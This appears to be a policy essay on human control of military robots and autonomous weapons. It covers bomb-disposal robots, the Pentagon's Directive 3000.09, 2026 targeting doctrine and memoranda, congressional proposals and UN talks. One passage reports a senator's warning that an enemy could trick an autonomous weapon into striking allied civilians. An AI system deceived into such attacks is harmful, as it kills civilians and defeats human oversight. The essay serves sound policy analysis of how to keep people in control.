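Suppose a technician working by hand needs 10 minutes to deal with a bomb and runs a 1% risk of death each time. An operator with a robot needs 40 minutes and fails in 15% of cases, after which the technician has to walk up anyway. Although the robot is slower and less reliable, using it first cuts the technician's approaches over 100 bombs from 100 to 15, and the expected number of deaths at the bomb from 1 to 0.15.

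Using the robot first adds about 52 hours over the 100 bombs. If eight people wait nearby, as Rivero's team and its guards did, they spend about 420 more person-hours beside the road. The robot still saves lives overall unless waiting there kills more than about one person in 500 every hour. The risk might be that high where drones attack anything that stays in the open, and the team would then have to work from better cover or make the robot faster. A drone that shows the ground in front of the robot's tracks could be the cheapest way to speed it up.

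Danger therefore changes the allocation of some functions much more than others. Driving and placing the charge must be done at the object, so they go to the robot even though it does them worse than a person would. Planning the route and choosing the response can stay with a person, who does them best and doesn't need to be at the object. Classification is in between, because a person can do it from a safe distance but somewhat less accurately than at the object.

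A cheap robot can also change what the team tries to do. A technician has to know a good deal about an object before touching it, but a team that can afford to lose a robot might blow up everything suspicious. It would then hardly matter whether the technician or the robot was better at classifying objects. In the example, this would take 30 charges instead of two and leave up to 30 holes in a road that trucks need.

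### The work that the robot creates

Bidochko wants armies to judge ground robots mainly by the hours of human exposure they prevent, along with missions completed, tonnes delivered and repair time. Exposure prevented is a much better measure than the number of robots lost, as the rescue of the trapped soldier shows. But armies have to subtract the hours of exposure that the robots themselves cause, and the eight functions in the table include hardly any of those hours.

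On the one-kilometre road, driving at 1 kilometre per hour takes an hour, examining 30 objects takes another, and dealing with two bombs takes 80 minutes, for a total of 200 minutes. If the drone can fly for 30 minutes, it needs seven batteries and has to land six times to change them. During each change, the robot has to wait or work without its second view and its relay, unless the team has another drone. Someone also has to prepare the charges, keep the two machines' maps aligned and notice when the metal detector stops working.

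Ukraine's experience suggests how much of this work there is. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, describes an armed robot that reportedly held a position for 45 days with no soldiers there, but needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times. Rivero reports that Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of ten to twelve people to repair robots and adapt them to new jamming. American teams in Iraq and Afghanistan sent broken robots back to factories in Massachusetts, which would take far too long in a war where several are destroyed each day. Trenches will also need to be wider, smoother and better protected from above, according to the head of a foundation that works in Ukraine, quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

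Much of this work takes place further from the enemy, so robots can still protect people even if they don't reduce the number an army needs. An army fighting abroad would have more trouble, because its spare parts and repair teams have to travel with it.

Recovering a stuck robot puts people at risk again. Suppose the robot on the dirt road throws a track 600 metres out, between two objects that nobody has examined. It blocks the road it was supposed to open. A soldier could probably refit the track in a few minutes, and the team will be strongly tempted to send one if the trucks are waiting. The team leader should decide before the mission starts whether to tow the robot out with a second one, blow it up or leave it there, and under what conditions, if any, a person may go and get it.

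## Who decides to use force: rules and doctrine

The team leader on the dirt road chooses how to deal with a suspected bomb partly because somebody has to answer for the choice. If tests showed that software chose better, a designer using the Fitts list would give it the job, but the army might still require the leader to decide. Rules on the use of force usually assign decisions by authority and treat ability as a condition that a machine has to meet before anyone may use it.

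The best-known rules are the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued as *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and revised in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. But it doesn't require anyone to show whether the weapon picks targets better or worse than a soldier, which is the comparison the Fitts list starts from.

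### Three categories of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does once the weapon is switched on. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, except that it dropped the word "human" before "operator" and defined an operator as a person.

| Category | What the operator does | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target, or a specific group of targets | Approval (in the loop) |
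| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable | Veto (on the loop) |
| Autonomous without supervision | Nothing further; the weapon selects and attacks targets | No intervention (out of the loop) |

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* offers the first two of these matches as approximations. The first is the loosest, because the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select the target but need not approve the moment of attack. Software may find and identify possible targets, rank those the operator has selected, choose when to fire, and steer the weapon. An attack drone with terminal guidance is therefore semi-autonomous even in its last seconds, when nobody can stop it.

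The term "specific group" of targets is harder to apply. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The directive lets an operator select "a particular formation of enemy tanks", so the swarm seems to be semi-autonomous. But the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them individually. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank could travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, which gives a search area of about 314 square kilometres. Software that decides which tanks in that area belonged to the formation is selecting targets, however the weapon is classified.

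Supervision corresponds more closely to a veto, but the directive sets no minimum time for the operator to react, so the 15 seconds a Patriot operator has might count as supervision.

The same hardware can also fall into different categories. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, who can veto an attack. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to Just Security, which would mean the operator has to approve each attack. Outsiders may be unable to tell which arrangement a force used. Some analysts believe that Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this.

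The directive and its categories don't apply to mines, even though a sea mine has nobody in the loop. They also don't apply to cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

### What counts as appropriate judgement

The Pentagon has no formal definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a ship defending itself against missiles needs a different level of human judgment from a drone over a town.

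The directive does give the phrase some meaning. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or stop or request more input. Its display must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement. But a commander who chose an area and a time limit an hour earlier might satisfy these rules, and so might an operator who approves every shot. The phrase therefore doesn't settle how to divide decisions between people and machines, and violations are hard to prove.

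Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts this. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, more accurately told Breaking Defense and other outlets that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

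### Senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They check that the design allows for human judgement and limits the harm from failures, and that the weapon has passed a legal review. The deputy secretary can waive these requirements in cases of urgent military need.

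Many weapons are exempt. The airfield under drone attack shows where the line falls.

| Arrangement at the airfield | Operator's say | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile attacks only the drone that the operator selected | Approval | No, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Missiles fire at a mass of incoming drones unless the operator stops them | Veto | No, because they defend a base with people on it |
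| The same missiles fire and nobody can stop them | None | Yes |
| A jammer cuts the drones' radio links without asking | None | Probably not, because it uses non-lethal means against equipment |
| Armed drones fly out to hunt the people launching the attack | Veto | Yes, because this is not local defence and the targets are people |

The operator has a veto in both the second and last rows, but only weapons in the last row need a senior review. The rules sensibly take the target and purpose into account, which a single level of automation would not have done. The exemption for defensive weapons is less reassuring, because Patriot's automatic mode, which fired on a friendly F/A-18 in 2003, would probably qualify. Exempt weapons skip the senior review but still go through testing and legal review.

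Frequent software changes create another difficulty, because a weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ "substantially" from those the officials approved. If engineers retrain the software every week, somebody has to decide every week whether the difference is substantial.

Outsiders can't see how well the reviews work. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. A legislative provision collected by ETO AGORA would require the defence secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons and expected duration. It would not cover ordinary approvals or decisions that a weapon needs no review.

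### The doctrine and the memorandum of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to attack. The document is unclassified but unpublished, and the public account comes from a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. According to Bloomberg, the doctrine states that a person initiates actions in current practice, and a new chapter envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

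At best, this would replace approval with a veto, since a person who monitors an action may not be able to stop it. Fitts and colleagues also thought people were bad at monitoring. But the chapter is about the future and does not authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Even if that is true today, it does not guarantee the same for the systems the new chapter describes.

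On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year. The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". For a weapon, this is weaker than a veto because the correction may come after the first attack.

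The memorandum also addresses whether a company that supplies AI may limit how the armed forces use it. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, link the rule on contracts to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic had insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Anthropic's objection was partly about the technology's ability, but the memorandum's rule concerns authority and leaves open whether the technology is reliable enough.

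A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) doubted that anyone could analyse the risks of a new directive properly in 90 days, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. His most original point is that an enemy might trick an autonomous weapon into hitting an ally's civilians to persuade that ally to close its bases to American forces. This could help the enemy more than destroying the weapon would. Tests against ordinary targets would not reveal this risk.

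The deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, because searches up to early December 2026 found neither a new directive nor an announcement of one. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for uncrewed forces should start operating by October 2027, but did not mention the directive. It is therefore unknown what an update has changed or would change, and the 2023 version remains the latest public text.

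### Congress and the auditors

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further than the directive in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main requirements:

- operators can supervise a system, intervene and end its action;
- a fail-safe mechanism lets people take manual control;
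- the system records the data and the logic it used to select targets;
- the Pentagon keeps a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- no autonomous system or AI makes the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The bill would also write the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law, but it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The register could be the most useful of these measures. A record of Patriot's near misses before 2003 might have prompted somebody to act. The requirement to let people intervene is harder to apply. A strict reading would rule out a drone that continues after jamming has cut its link, even if a person chose the target. The bill could also add work for the testing office that would check the weapons, which faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

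In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a different set of Pentagon guidelines, six principles for "responsible AI". According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, including tools that identify targets. Six of the ten officials said their teams had found risks in using the systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

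The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it can't show how common these problems are. The principles come from a memo and are not binding, so the survey is not evidence that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. But the policy relies on training and monitoring, and the office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

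### How much control, and when

Campaigners for "meaningful human control" generally want a person to judge each attack. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. Both judgments can change within minutes, for example when a family walks out of a house, so only a person who considers the particular attack can take everything into account. That person can also be held responsible for the decision.

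However, approval can be an empty formality. An operator with nine seconds for each drone can hardly judge anything. People can also decide wrongly, as the captain of the *Gettysburg* did when he personally decided to fire on friendly jets. These are reasons to give people more time and better information, but they don't show that removing the person would help. A drone that loses its radio link after a pilot has chosen its target is a harder problem. The campaigners must either count that earlier choice as control and say how much earlier it may be, or accept that their rule bans a drone that a person aimed at a particular tank 20 seconds before impact.

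Others look for control across a weapon's whole life, from its design and testing to the choice of where and when to use it. Deveraux's argument for judgement throughout an engagement is close to this view. The loss of the Tornado supports this view, because the people who set Patriot's broad criteria for recognising a missile influenced the outcome more than the crew did.

But early decisions go out of date. Suppose a commander checks that a stretch of road is free of civilians, and that civilian vehicles enter it at random, one every five hours on average. The probability that at least one has entered after *t* hours is:

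1 − e^(−t/5)

It is about 6% after 20 minutes and about 70% after six hours. The commander made the same careful decision in both cases, but that decision is a poor guide to conditions on the road six hours later. Control before launch therefore needs limits on time and area that suit the place. Such control also spreads responsibility among programmers, testers, officials and commanders, who can each blame another.

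A third group accepts autonomous attacks where people are too slow. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people cannot handle the data or the pace of decisions in a war of massed drones, and that it now takes three to six people to send one small drone at a target. The case is most persuasive for defence. If fifty drones approach a base and its operators can judge only ten, a rule that requires their approval lets forty through to attack the people on the base.

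The need for speed justifies something like the directive's exemption for local defence much better than it justifies autonomous weapons that search for targets, because the defenders of a base cannot choose when an attack comes, while a force hunting for tanks can usually choose when to start. CSIS also warns that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, but says in the same paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a weapon, though Russia has come closest. The second statement is safer, because the claims about Russia's V2U drone rest partly on Ukrainian intelligence.

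The International Committee of the Red Cross combines parts of these views. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts all others. In 2021 it proposed limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, and requiring human supervision. These rules could allow a missile system to defend an airfield from drones without a person approving each shot.

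This is a practical compromise because it sets the strictest limits where mistakes are worst. But a weapon that attacks tanks also kills their crews, so the line between targeting people and targeting equipment is less clear than it sounds. States would also have to agree on how predictable a weapon must be, which is especially hard for software trained on examples.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

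States had their best chance to turn such ideas into law at a five-day conference in Geneva. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

On 21 November the members instead agreed on a two-year process. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate", so the members will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will write it and recommend whether it should be binding. According to a Reuters account relayed in Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

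The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) also reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that a month earlier, in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations.

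Both reactions are fair, but the Red Cross's is more realistic about the next two years. The experts now have to produce a text, which is progress after more than a decade of discussion. But any one member can still block it, and the states that resisted binding rules in November will take part. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. That would avoid the veto, but the treaty would probably not include the countries developing many of the weapons. Until new rules are agreed, the general law of war applies, and each country decides how much say a person keeps.

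### Command in advance

Some researchers think that "control" is the wrong standard for weapons that act faster than people or beyond radio range. In a 2023 chapter, "Meaningful Human Command", Kate Devitt proposed that commanders write an "advance control directive" before a mission. She took the idea from medicine, where patients can state beforehand which treatments they would accept if they became unable to speak.

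For the scattered tanks, the order might allow the drones to attack one type of tank inside a 4-by-4-kilometre square for 30 minutes, but never within 500 metres of a village. The drones would then search 16 square kilometres instead of 314. Investigators could later compare the order with what the drones did, which makes command in advance easier to check than "appropriate judgment". Command in advance also still works when jamming cuts the link.

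The order fails when something happens that the commander did not foresee. Suppose refugees in buses take shelter beside the tanks, well away from any village. The order permits the attack, but the commander probably would not. The order could require the drones to break off whenever they detect something it doesn't cover, but this would help only if their software can recognise a bus full of people. The commander also needs time to think, and an officer who signs dozens of such orders an hour would be in the same position as the artillery officer who signed for the software's checks.

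Command in advance is therefore a good addition to approval for short missions in places the commander knows well, but a poor substitute for it in a town. The word "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". A usable rule would need to set a maximum duration and area, and the minimum information the commander must have before signing.

### Naming the functions

CSIS wants to change the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover any "agent" that can select and attack targets without a human operator, including software that directs other weapons from a headquarters. This would close a gap, because a simple drone may need no autonomy if software elsewhere has chosen its target and ordered the strike.

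The definition would still exclude software that recommends targets to an officer who approves nearly every recommendation. CSIS also suggests the directive cover any agent whose actions can lead to destruction, which could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries. A wider definition covers more systems but does not specify what a person does in each.

A definition could instead name each function the machine performs and how much control a person has over it. For the swarm, such a definition might look like this.

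| Function | Who performs it | What a person can do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the formation | Brigade commander | Decide | Before launch |
| Find tanks in the area | Software | Nothing | 20 minutes later |
| Judge which tanks belonged to the formation | Software | Nothing | After the tanks scatter |
| Steer into a tank | Software | Veto while the link works | Last seconds |

The third row shows that the machine has started to select targets, a problem that the label "semi-autonomous" hides. A reviewer could demand that an operator confirm each tank, or that the drones return if the formation has broken up. The list also covers headquarters software, which would be listed as performing one or more functions.

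Such a list can run to dozens of rows and changes with every software update, and governments would keep most of it secret. A treaty would still need a clear boundary, such as a ban on weapons that select people as targets. These objections are weaker for a national review. The three categories could still determine which weapons go to the senior officials, who would then examine the functions one by one. Directive 3000.09 already requires displays that distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, so the engineers should have much of the list before the review begins.
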